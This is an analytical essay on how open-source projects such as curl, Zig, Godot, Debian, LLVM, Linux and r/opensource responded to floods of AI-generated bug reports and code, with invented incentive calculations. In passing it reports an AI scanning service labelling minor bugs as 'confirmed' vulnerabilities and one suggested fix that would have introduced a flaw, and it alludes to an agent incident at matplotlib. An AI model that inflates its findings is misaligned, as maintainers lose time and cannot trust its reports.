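curl kept receiving bug reports. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, one of his weekly emails, mentions twelve submissions on HackerOne in a week, none of them confirmed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, describes a week that began with seven reports in 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, and the team spent a good while on them before concluding that none was a vulnerability. By then, curl had already received 20 reports that year.

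### Why questions, bans and ridicule failed

Stenberg had tried to discourage bad reports without ending the rewards. He first required people to say whether they had used AI. In the announcement that OSnews quotes, he warned that anyone who answered yes could expect follow-up questions to prove "actual intelligence". Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to AI use. They could avoid the extra work by falsely answering no, and the team had no reliable way to tell.

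Stenberg also banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts the next day. He found HackerOne's reputation system too weak to keep them out. Shutting out unknown accounts, as Ghostty does for pull requests, would have been risky for curl because most of its security reports come from people who have never sent it anything.

Public ridicule worked to some degree, although, like Ghostty's public list, it does little to deter people who can drop an alias. In the same week as the seven reports, someone whom Stenberg had mocked on the social network Mastodon complained that he had "ruined their professional life". He thought this was an exaggeration, because he knew only the person's alias, not their name or even their continent. But the conversation reminded him that the sender might be a misled teenager who would learn from the mistake. He accepted that he should show some restraint,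 though he still thought it right to make fun of people who report flaws they don't understand.

Another weakness of bans and ridicule was that somebody had to read a report before punishing the sender. A fee would have applied before anyone read the report, but Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create work and the charge would deter some people with genuine findings. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for a valid one. Reporters would then break even only if half their reports were valid, and even in curl's good years only about one in six was.

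### Ending payment without banning AI

On 14 January 2026, Stenberg opened a pull request to remove the bounty from curl's documentation. In his email two days later, he said he wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". According to the new text, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties give people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. Rewards had by then reached $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw.

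The maintainers continued to ban and ridicule people who sent slop, but they didn't forbid AI. They were using it themselves, and AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* notes that outsiders had used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A Swedish news report excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports.

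To enforce a ban on AI, a triager has to decide whether a report came from an AI system, and Stenberg couldn't do that for many of the bad reports he received in 2025. Ending payment avoids the question because it applies to every report, and senders can decide whether to continue. But good researchers lose their rewards too, including any who never used AI.

The earlier condition for sending a report, $pB > c$, weighed the expected reward against the effort, and with one addition it shows who would stop. Some people also value the recognition that comes with a confirmed vulnerability. If that is worth $V$ to them, they will send a report when

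$$p(B + V) > c.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is $500, recognition is worth $50 and a report takes $2 of effort. A report is then worth sending if its chance of success is above about 0.4% with the reward, or above 4% without it. Removing the reward would stop someone who pastes in unchecked AI output with a 1% chance of success, but not a researcher whose AI-assisted reports succeed 15% of the time. A ban on AI would stop both if they obeyed it.

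### From slop to real vulnerabilities

On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", though he wasn't sure why. The maintainers had moved bug reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when they ended the bounty, and some people might not have found the new place to report bugs yet.

On 25 February, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security reporting moves back to Hackerone* that curl would return from GitHub to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. GitHub's system emailed whole reports to the team, which could leak secrets, and the maintainers couldn't use it to publish invalid reports or label them as slop.

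Reports then became more frequent again but were much better. On 3 April, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Stenberg described a change from an "AI slop tsunami" to a "plain security report tsunami". By 22 April, he no longer considered slop a problem (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. The team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024.

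In May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, a number that had taken two months to reach two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Later that month, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was averaging more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

The team still had more invalid reports to deal with, because the total number of reports rose. In early 2025, it received two reports a week and 5% were valid, which works out to one vulnerability every ten weeks and almost two other reports each week. It now receives seven a week and 15% are valid, or about one vulnerability and six other reports. Many of the others are useful, since Stenberg estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports identified an ordinary bug. But roughly three a week identify nothing, which is more than all the invalid reports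 in early 2025. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover slightly different periods.

A real vulnerability also makes more work than a fake one, because someone has to verify it, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory (a detailed public warning). By late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work, so ending the bounty had not given him his time back. He normally works about 50 hours a week on curl but was now working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

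### Was it the money, the tools or the people?

The drop in February fits the idea that the reward had attracted bad reports. The slop didn't resume after curl returned to HackerOne, so the brief move to GitHub probably wasn't the cause of the drop. But rewards can't fully explain the original flood. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Node.js, Ruby and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or declined slightly during the year when curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

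Stenberg credited the improvement mostly to better tools. When someone on Mastodon asked what had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He left out the bounty he had ended weeks earlier, but other projects' experience supports him. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty in January. The respondents were people who follow Stenberg and chose to answer, so they aren't a representative sample.

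Better tools don't explain as well why the slop stopped, because people could still use them carelessly. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. Curl's reports began to improve that same month. Bugcrowd's clients include OpenAI and T-Mobile, whose systems are very different from curl, but the contrast suggests that money still attracted slop after the tools had improved.

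The people sending reports may also have changed. Stenberg had predicted that the best reporters would stay without payment, but most reporters use aliases, so it is hard to know whether the same people got better tools or new people replaced them. Some reporters now work for AI companies. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to report a flaw that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. It was the first flaw since October 2023 that curl's maintainers rated high severity. Tong reported it seven and a half months after the rewards ended, and an AI company's employee presumably needs a bounty less than a freelance researcher does.

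The most likely explanation combines all three. Ending the reward drove away many of the people sending unchecked reports, and better tools helped the remaining reporters, and perhaps new ones, find more real flaws. Bringing back the reward for a few months would be a good test, but overworked maintainers have little reason to try it.

### A month off and a more public process

In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, though customers with paid support contracts would still get help. The pause shut out careful human researchers as well as AI users, so for a month it was stricter than any ban on AI-generated reports.

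Afterwards, Stenberg called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. One report reached his private email address, and he ignored it. He had expected that some companies might buy support contracts to avoid the pause, but none did. He took this as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though they may not have noticed the pause.

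The break didn't solve the problem. In October, Stenberg saw no end to the "avalanche" and said all the key maintainers were overloaded. From 26 October, the maintainers required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public issue tracker and kept only the more serious ones private. In recent years, the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions as below high severity. Handling reports publicly lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work on each report. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix, a risk the maintainers accepted because they saw no way to avoid it.

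Curl's maintainers are also becoming less willing to count trivial problems as vulnerabilities. Even so, by mid-November they had confirmed 81 in 2026, almost as many as the 87 confirmed through the bounty in nearly seven years. Curl could therefore stop offering rewards and still learn about many flaws. The 2026 total isn't limited to outsiders' reports, though, so it doesn't show that people work harder without pay.

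Curl's maintainers now request some of the reports they review. In late October, one of them enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November the team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Similarly, a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model in May had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed with only one. Stenberg thinks the scanner's reports are of high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he may withdraw curl from the service if the findings remain so minor.

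### Other bounties that stopped

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, later also stopped accepting new submissions. It had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of payouts going to discoveries and 20% to repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was helping people find flaws faster and in more places. HackerOne was concerned about the balance between discoveries and the capacity to fix them, a problem that can make a bounty unsustainable even when the reports are good.

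The pause cut off Node.js, which had paid rewards through the fund since 2016. In *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, its maintainers stress that the decision wasn't theirs and that they have no budget of their own for rewards. They still accept reports through HackerOne. Node.js was one of the paying projects whose report volume had stayed roughly flat in HackerOne's comparison, so the loss of its bounty probably shouldn't be counted as a reaction to a flood of bad AI reports there.

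Node.js had also introduced a minimum HackerOne Signal, a score based on the quality of a person's previous reports. Like Ghostty's vouching system, the minimum filters people by their record, whether or not they use AI.

The case of Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, is more like curl's. The company paused its bug bounty in April 2026 because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports" and hoped to restart it later.

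### Exhaustion, argument and the right to appeal

None of these programmes cites fear of retaliation. Stenberg can't have been reacting to the matplotlib attack, because he proposed ending the bounty about four weeks before it happened. He used the phrase "terror reporting" to mean sending in AI-generated security reports, not threats. He wrote that the endless slop took a "serious mental toll", and he complained about people who made "extreme efforts" to argue for their findings but wouldn't help to fix them. In the January dispute over ridicule, the maintainer was the one who had criticised someone in public.

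One reporter took a disagreement with the curl team to MITRE, the organisation that rules on disputes over CVEs, which are entries in a widely used public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In December 2025, the team had fixed a bug in how curl checks website certificates but decided that it was too unlikely to harm anyone to deserve a CVE. MITRE passed the reporter's dispute to curl on 10 February and asked for the team's reasons again in May and June. Each time, the team sent much the same answer and a link to the original discussion, which was already public. MITRE ruled in curl's favour on 24 June.

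An appeal makes refusing a report more work, though it isn't retaliation. The maintainers held firm, and because they routinely published rejected reports, they could defend the decision by sending the same link three times. Few volunteers could answer a personal attack that easily.

The possibility of an appeal limits what curl's maintainers will refuse. They considered dismissing every low-severity report, but Stenberg concluded that if they denied a CVE to a genuine vulnerability, somebody else would assign one. This seems to be the closest they have come to accepting reports because of the possible consequences of refusing them. They were worried about being overruled when they were wrong, which is a much healthier pressure than fear of a public attack.

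## What a blanket ban costs

If Stenberg had banned AI instead of ending payment, by April 2026 curl's team would have had to reject nearly every report, including those of real vulnerabilities, or ignore the signs of AI use. Maintainers with blanket bans risk facing the same choice with code, and their rules also affect people who never send slop.

### A faster compiler that Zig didn't want

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, may be the most prominent software written in Zig. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its developers rely heavily on AI. They keep a fork of Zig, their own copy of the code, which they can change freely. On 30 April, Willison (2026) reported that they had made Bun compile four times as fast by changing Zig's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. They didn't plan to offer the changes to Zig because of its "strict ban on LLM-authored contributions".

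One of Zig's core contributors said the team wouldn't have wanted these changes even without the AI ban, though everyone else who uses Zig seems to lose out. In a forum discussion, *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, the contributor called AI "entirely besides the point" and explained the team's reasons.

The first change lets the compiler analyse several parts of a program at once. Zig's team had long planned this, but the language had to change first, because the result could depend on the order in which the compiler examined the parts. Zig 0.16.0 included some of the necessary changes and Bun's fork did not, so the fork might compile a program on one attempt and reject it on the next. The second change splits up the work of LLVM, the software that produces the final machine code. The contributor had no objection in principle but saw little room for further gains. Bun still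 took 20 seconds to compile, which Zig's team considered far too long. On one common type of processor, the team's own replacement for LLVM had already cut the time to build Zig's compiler from two minutes to 31 seconds. Another new feature recompiles only the parts that have changed, which cut rebuilding to less than 0.4 seconds.

The contributor had an interest in defending Zig, but other users can repeat the timings. If the account is right, Zig's maintainers would have rejected the same patch from a human. Matplotlib's maintainers eventually reached that conclusion about MJ Rathbun's code. Bun's developers had also published their work, so Zig's team could still learn from it. Zig seems to have lost very little from the ban in this case.

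In the same discussion, one member predicted that projects such as Ghostty, which screen contributors carefully, would improve faster than projects with bans and draw people away from them. The member also thought nobody could enforce a ban. Another replied that competent developers, such as the people behind Ghostty and Bun, would respect one anyway. If so, a ban is most effective against the people whose AI-assisted code is most likely to be good.

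### Security flaws that AI finds

Zig's maintainers forbid LLMs for issues, pull requests and comments. Redox's maintainers close issues clearly labelled as AI-generated. Taken literally, either rule would require maintainers to dismiss a correct report of a dangerous flaw because an AI system wrote it. There appears to be no documented case of this.

Supporters of the complete ban that Debian rejected in August had anticipated the problem and excluded "upstream patches/security fixes" from its scope. Upstream projects write the software that Debian packages, so an AI-written fix to a web browser, for example, could still have reached Debian's users.

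Reports are easier to exempt from a ban than code. Maintainers can check a report and fix the problem themselves, so no AI-generated code has to enter the project. This avoids most of the copyright problem, but maintainers still have to do all the checking. A member of Zig's forum suggested that people could use AI to look for bugs, reproduce each one by hand, and then file a separate ticket for each. The same person admitted that an outright ban might be the only way for a popular project to avoid being overwhelmed by noise.

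A project that accepts flaws found by AI but requires people to write the reports takes up perhaps an hour of the finder's time. Refusing the discoveries as well leaves the project's users at greater risk, because attackers can run the same tools and won't follow the project's rules.

### Who r/opensource turned away

Programmers use r/opensource, the main Reddit forum for open source, to announce projects and find users. On 24 October 2026, a moderator, Wolvereness, posted new rules under the title "Your tokens aren't valuable: No more AI". (AI models process text in pieces called tokens, and AI companies charge by the token.) According to Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, the central rule bars any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". Anyone who posts LLM output "will never be welcome back", according to Linux Magazine's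 *r/opensource Bans AI-Assisted and AI-Related Projects* (2026).

Other rules affect projects that don't involve AI. A project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an open-source licence, an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The person posting it needs a Reddit account that is at least a year old and has significant activity. *Reddit's r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the moderators no longer accept requests for new maintainers or common student projects such as PDF viewers.

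Registered nonprofits can ask in advance to skip some of these minimums. Anyone else who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators estimated that they received 20 such messages a day, which would take volunteers an hour if each needed three minutes. That workload was a real problem, but the moderators could also have learned of their own mistakes from those messages.

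One programmer, bikes-n-math, had maintained a package for nine years without using AI. It had more than 300 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, but it no longer qualified for posting on the forum because it had only one contributor. The minimum number of contributors is separate from the rule on AI, but the two are probably connected. Someone can use AI to generate an app in an afternoon, but not to produce a year of maintenance or recruit two other contributors, so the minimums save moderators from judging how the code was made. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* that young projects need users and contributors before they can post on the forum, which is one of the places where they would have found them.

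The moderators told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", because they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts. Zig's maintainers, who faced the same difficulty, also forbid AI translation, but they let people post in their native language and leave readers to translate the posts with their own tools. This is less convenient for readers, but it keeps AI-written English out of the discussion without excluding people who don't speak English.

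Dan Brown, another r/opensource moderator, who posts as ssddanbrown, objected to the language rule and especially to "how it was said". He had learned of the changes from automatic notifications and saw no sign that anyone had consulted the other moderators. He also credited Wolvereness with most of the difficult moderation work. On 26 October, he announced he was leaving the team because of the stress and the growing dispute.

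The same day, Wolvereness promised to adjust the rules. More than a dozen commenters had asked whether they now excluded the Linux kernel, since Torvalds uses AI in his work on it. Wolvereness replied that Linux was still welcome but admitted that there was "no 'objective' way" to apply the policy. Developers of unknown projects still had to guess whether their work was allowed, and they risked a permanent ban for asking.

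In the moderators' defence, they run a forum and don't control anyone's code. Popular AI, which opposes the rules, accepts that a private forum can choose what to publish and that exclusion doesn't affect a project's licence or its GitHub repository. Critics soon set up rival forums, and the r/opensource moderators mentioned one of them, r/TrueOpenSource, as a possible alternative. Losing access to r/opensource still hurts a solo developer with no other audience.

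Bans could also exclude disabled programmers. Someone who can't type for long might dictate a short instruction and let an AI tool write the code. There appear to be no studies of how bans affect such people and no documented cases of one being turned away, so the extent of the harm is unknown. Wolvereness suggested allowing incidental accessibility features such as automatic captions, but that wouldn't help a programmer who needs AI to write. Debian's proposed ban had no exception for disability. Another Debian proposal would have required people to write all their messages without AI but let moderators make "narrow and tailored exceptions". Moderators could have made one for a disabled contributor, but the contributor would have had to ask first.

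### What happens when reviewers guess

Reviewers who enforce a ban will sometimes be wrong about which submissions are AI-generated. In an invented example, a project gets 100 submissions, and people used AI for 30 of them. A reviewer spots 24 of those 30 and wrongly suspects 7 of the other 70.

| | AI used | No AI used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer suspects AI | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Reviewer doesn't suspect AI | 6 | 63 | 69 |
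| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The ban stops 24 of the 30 AI-assisted submissions and lets six through. Seven of the 31 people under suspicion, or about 23%, did nothing wrong.

The share of false accusations rises if the ban succeeds in keeping AI users away. If only 10 of the 100 submissions involve AI, the same reviewer catches eight, misses two and wrongly suspects nine, so more than half of the accusations are false. In general, if AI users make up a share $a$ of all submitters, the false share is

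$$\frac{0.1(1-a)}{0.1(1-a)+0.8a},$$

which is above one half whenever $a$ is below about 11%. A reviewer at a project where the ban is working well should therefore be more hesitant to accuse anyone.

The reviewer's guesses also become less accurate if better AI tools make AI-generated code harder to recognise. If the reviewer spots only 40% of the original 30 AI-generated submissions, 12 accusations are correct, the same seven are wrong, and 18 AI-generated submissions go undetected.

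Supporters of bans don't generally claim they can catch everyone. The Debian developers who proposed the complete ban accepted that it could be difficult to enforce, but called it "a statement of intent" and trusted colleagues to follow it in good faith. That is reasonable for a group whose members know one another. Relying on trust also suggests that reviewers should investigate only when the evidence of AI use is strong, because false accusations could do the project a lot of harm. The seven innocent people in the example lose little if the reviewer asks a question and believes a sensible answer, but much more under rules like those of r/opensource, where a moderator relies on personal judgement, the penalty can be permanent and asking for an exception is itself an offence.

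### Why bans fall hardest on people who disclose

Now suppose that all 30 AI users submit code good enough to merge, and that 10 disclose their AI use while the other 20 hide it. Under a blanket ban, the reviewer rejects all 10 disclosed submissions, and detects and rejects 16 of the other 20. The project accepts only four of the 30, all from people who hid their AI use.

Let $A$ be the value of an accepted submission to the person who sends it and $K$ the cost of being caught hiding AI use. Disclosure is worth nothing under the ban, while concealment is worth

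$$0.2A - 0.8K,$$

which is positive if $K$ is less than a quarter of $A$. For someone with a well-known name, $K$ is probably large enough to make concealment a bad idea, so they stay away or write the code by hand. Someone using a throwaway account has almost nothing to lose, which is also the weakness of Ghostty's public list.

A conditional policy can reverse the incentive. If reviewers accept more than 20% of disclosed submissions and still reject any undisclosed AI use they notice, even someone with no reputation does better by disclosing.

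Nexus Mods, a site where players share video game modifications, rejected a ban for this reason in November 2026. Its co-owner Foledinho, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Nexus Mods introduces "mandatory" AI disclosures*, argued that a ban wouldn't remove AI from people's work but "will prevent people from mentioning its use". Authors must now declare whether they used AI and explain how, and users can filter out AI-generated work. Foledinho admitted that some people still wouldn't disclose their AI use. This happened at curl, where people soon learned to answer no when maintainers asked about AI, to avoid the extra questions. Mandatory disclosure works only if people lose little by being honest, and a filter that hides their work could come to discourage honesty too.

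Some supporters of bans would reply that the rule is meant to turn away people who admit to using AI, and that those who lie are responsible for the consequences. The maintainers of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, decline "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. When readers of Slashdot's *Debian Decides* asked how GCC could tell, one answered that the rule was about liability rather than detection, and that the contributor would be to blame if AI-generated code later had to be removed. No court seems to have tested this, and blaming the contributor is not much use when the account is anonymous. But the argument explains why a project might want a rule that it can't enforce well.

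### Debian's two rounds of argument

Debian's developers had argued about AI for months before their vote in August. In February, Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft, *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), that would have allowed AI-assisted work. He based parts of it on rules from the Linux Foundation, Fedora and matplotlib. He disclosed that he had used AI tools to improve the text and that one had suggested the seventh point.

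In a reply on Debian's mailing list (2026), one person accused the draft of playing down the ethical problem. The person argued that AI companies behaved unethically and were trying to "make us all complicit", and wanted Debian to take a clear stand against generative AI and encourage other projects to follow. On this view, losing some useful code is no objection to a ban, because the project is refusing to benefit from something it considers wrong.

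Thorsten Glaser resubmitted a counter-proposal that would treat AI-generated work as no more free than the model used to make it, so work made with a model that didn't meet Debian's standards for free software couldn't enter Debian's main collection. Another developer objected (2026) that this would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM and everything that depends on them. An operating system without those would be of little use to most people.

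That round ended without a decision. By the August vote, supporters of a complete ban had narrowed it to work done directly for Debian, which largely answered the objection about the kernel. Debian's packaging methods have changed over the years, and the supporters claimed that an LLM would mix conventions from different periods. An experienced developer could correct the result, but a newcomer wouldn't know what was wrong. On copyright, they pointed out that Debian already refuses human work with an unclear licence, and they saw no reason to make an exception for LLM output.

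Supporters of the milder ban on AI output probably made the better case. They objected that people who generate material with AI leave the extra checking to others, and they expected this to erode trust between colleagues. This argument would hold even if AI code improved on average, as long as someone else still had to check it.

One proposal to accept AI work called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable", since people were already using the tools. The winning proposal's supporters thought AI could free volunteers' time for work that needs expertise and judgement. Nussbaum's revised proposal, which asked people to disclose substantial AI use, beat the complete ban by 273 votes to 111. It lost to the winning proposal, which only encourages disclosure, by 203 to 148, though the two also differed in other ways.

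Allowing AI can drive people away too. After Debian's vote, the developer who wrote the winning proposal said "I regret the loss of contributors", but acknowledged that Debian would have lost some whichever side won. He suggested revisiting the question in about two years. Another developer spoke of a "very large minority" who had wanted to ban or discourage AI. On the milder option of discouraging it, they may even have been a majority, since the proposal to avoid LLMs because of climate damage beat "none of the above" by 225 to 176, though it lost to the winning proposal. A fair comparison should therefore count both the people excluded by bans and those who leave because there is no ban.

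Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer, found his own vote difficult. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026), he wrote that the subject was tense and that he was glad the ballot was secret so that people weren't scared. He was writing about colleagues rather than hostile agents, but secrecy protected voters in the way Schelling had described.

### When the refused work gets better

Another invented calculation shows how the cost of a ban changes as AI improves. Suppose that a sound change is worth 10 to a project, that reviewing any change costs 3, and that reviewers catch every faulty one. If a share $g$ of AI submissions is sound, reviewing one is worth

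$$10g - 3.$$

When 10% of submissions are sound, reviewing each one loses the project 2 on average, so a ban saves it 200 for every 100 submissions. When half are sound, the same ban loses it 200. The break-even point is 30%, so a ban that was justified when the project adopted it could be a net loss a year later if the share of sound submissions has risen above that level.

The quality of submissions rose in some places in 2026, including in curl's security reports. Linux's maintainers formalised their rules for accepting AI-assisted code in April, and Torvalds, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called AI "clearly a useful" tool in July. The evidence is patchy, since the curl example concerns reports rather than finished code, and Linux has far more experienced reviewers than most projects.

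Bans also become harder to maintain as other projects accept AI. Libreboot, free software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, is built on a project called coreboot. According to AndreyEx's *Libreboot отменяет запрет на использование ИИ для написания кода*, a Russian-language report, Libreboot's founder Leah Rowe replaced its complete ban in version 26.11 with a policy of reducing AI use. Coreboot accepts AI-assisted changes, so Libreboot was already distributing some. Removing them all would have taken more work than the project could manage and might have forced it to maintain large forks of other people's software.

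Libreboot's new policy still took a feature away from users. The project dropped support for thinkpad_acpi, which lets Linux control features of ThinkPad laptops, after somebody used AI to fix problems with its wireless connections. Users lost automatic control of the levels at which the battery starts and stops charging, which is a small loss because they can still set them by hand. Rowe plans to make an exception for a possible replacement for Intel's proprietary start-up code on some older computers. Rowe suspects that its developers used AI but will include it if the quality is good enough, because getting rid of proprietary code matters more to the project.

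Better AI could also reduce what projects lose by refusing some contributions. Willison mentions an argument he has seen elsewhere, that a maintainer has little reason to review a stranger's mostly AI-written pull request when they could have their own AI tool solve the same problem. If the tool can produce an equally good change, the project loses almost nothing by turning the stranger away. But the argument applies only if maintainers may use AI themselves. Ghostty's maintainers can, while NetBSD's developers would need special permission.

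## What a ban protects, and whether narrower rules would do

Many supporters of bans want to protect the process that turns newcomers into maintainers. A maintainer with a good AI tool may not need a newcomer's patch, but the project may still need new people. Supporters also want to save reviewers' time, protect their morale, have a person responsible for each change, and be free to refuse work without arguing every case.

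### Zig bets on people

Zig's maintainers often spend longer helping a newcomer finish a change than they would need to make it themselves. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, describes each review as a bet that the newcomer will stay and become more trusted and productive. He borrows a saying from poker, "you play the person, not the cards". One newcomer who stayed gave Zig its support for Windows resource files, which let programmers set a program's icon. Another did work on its cryptography code that Cro considers invaluable.

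On average, the bet pays off when

$$sW > r,$$

where $r$ is the extra time the first review takes, $s$ is the chance that the newcomer stays, and $W$ is the time they will later save the core team. Take invented values of four hours for $r$ and 200 hours for $W$. If one newcomer in 20 stays, the expected saving is 10 hours and the review is worth doing. If only one in 100 people who submit AI-generated code stays, the expected saving is two hours, so the review is a loss even if the code ends up working. Zig also gets more pull requests than its maintainers can handle, so an AI user has to be as good a bet as the other people waiting.

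Cro thinks they are a worse one. He describes pull requests full of invented code that wouldn't compile, and first submissions 10,000 lines long. Other people sent plausible code, and some denied using an LLM, but their answers to reviewers' questions contained an LLM's mistakes. Critics object that nobody can tell whether code came from an LLM. Cro replies that this misses the point, because the maintainers are choosing which people to invest in.

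Cro gives no figures, and his experience is probably a biased sample because reviewers mostly notice AI use when it goes badly. Someone who used AI well and didn't disclose it would look like a promising human contributor, and someone who used it well but respected the ban wouldn't have submitted anything. Cro accepts that a person could in theory use LLMs and still be a valuable contributor. His argument also depends on Zig having many other newcomers, which a small project may not have.

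### Godot's discouraged reviewers

Godot's *Contribution policy 2026* (2026), which announces stricter rules for contributing to the game engine, gives more weight to morale. The maintainers admit they were short of qualified reviewers before AI made things worse, and that they had "successfully ignored" the problem. Reviewing is tedious, but reviewers used to feel they were teaching someone who might later join them. An LLM doesn't learn from their feedback, and the maintainers find it much harder to justify spending their free time correcting one.

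Godot's maintainers also want every change to come from a person who can fix it later, and they don't trust heavy users of AI to understand their own code well enough. They already automatically banned autonomous agents from the project's GitHub repository. Under the new rules, contributors may not use AI to write substantial pieces of code or to write messages to other people. They may use it for menial tasks such as code completion, if they disclose it, and they may post machine translations of their own words.

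The maintainers call the rule on messages "a basic principle of respect". Like Redox's ban, Godot's rules let reviewers refuse openly AI-generated work without debating its merits, though that doesn't help when a contributor denies using AI.

### Testimony without measurements

These accounts come from reviewers and are believable about how the work feels. In February, Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, said of the flood of AI slop, "I don't know how long we can keep it up", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. Such accounts are evidence of the problem, but there appears to be no study of whether a ban shortens the queue, improves morale or helps a project keep more newcomers. Hora and colleagues counted what maintainers had written in their policies and didn't measure the policies' effects.

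Godot's records suggest that it will lose little openly AI-assisted code because of its ban. Over two release cycles before the new rules, the maintainers merged about 3,700 pull requests, and contributors had disclosed AI use in 47 of them, or 1.27%, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). Some of the 47 were Verschelde's own experiments. The figure leaves out undisclosed AI use. It also covers only merged work, so it doesn't measure the time reviewers spent on AI submissions they rejected, which is the time a ban is supposed to save.

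### LLVM keeps a person in the loop

The maintainers of LLVM, the compiler software that Zig's team is partly replacing, chose a narrower rule in January 2026. They previously had no formal policy against "nuisance contributions" made with LLMs, but saw more of them during 2025. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets people use any tool, but they must read and check everything before asking others to review it, be able to answer questions about it, and label contributions that contain substantial AI output.

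Agents may not act in the project's spaces unless a person approves what they do. The only exception is a bot that maintains some build files. Nobody may use AI on a "good first issue", the kind of task that Shambaugh had set aside at matplotlib. The policy also covers design proposals, comments and security reports.

LLVM's maintainers want a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. They call work that fails this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A maintainer who thinks a submission breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why it deserves review. Maintainers can also label a hopeless request "extractive" so that other reviewers spend less time on it. If the contributor doesn't improve the submission, moderators can lock the conversation.

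This procedure gives reviewers much of the freedom a ban would. They don't have to prove that someone used AI or list every fault, because the contributor has to show that the work deserves a review. LLVM's maintainers admit that nobody can measure a contribution's value objectively, and they rely on their own judgement. Contributors can dispute that judgement more easily than a flat ban, but good AI-assisted work can still be accepted.

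The maintainers of Blender, a 3D graphics program, have considered using disclosure to protect mentoring. Blender's *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* acknowledges that teaching a new developer can be worthwhile even when the reviewer could make the change faster alone. It says reviewers should therefore know whether they are working with a human, so they can decide when teaching is worth the effort. Disclosure would address Cro's concern without a ban, provided contributors told the truth.

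### Linux tries a disclosure tag

Linux's maintainers tried narrower rules instead of a ban. The rules that came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026 grew out of a meeting of senior maintainers in late 2025. Kernel developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what they had agreed but didn't commit to enforcing it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The original version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. An AI agent could not sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, and a person had to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it.

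Most people seem to have ignored the tag. It appeared on 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, during the development of Linux 7.3, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Dave Airlie, who maintains graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used LLMs. If AI was involved in 90% of changes too, contributors labelled only one AI-assisted change in nine, and a change without the tag had an 89% chance of involving AI. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others left the tag off partly because they feared a backlash.

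Their fear was reasonable, at least in other projects. Verschelde said that Godot's maintainers "mechanically trust it less" when a contributor discloses AI use, so honesty can put contributors at a disadvantage even without a ban.

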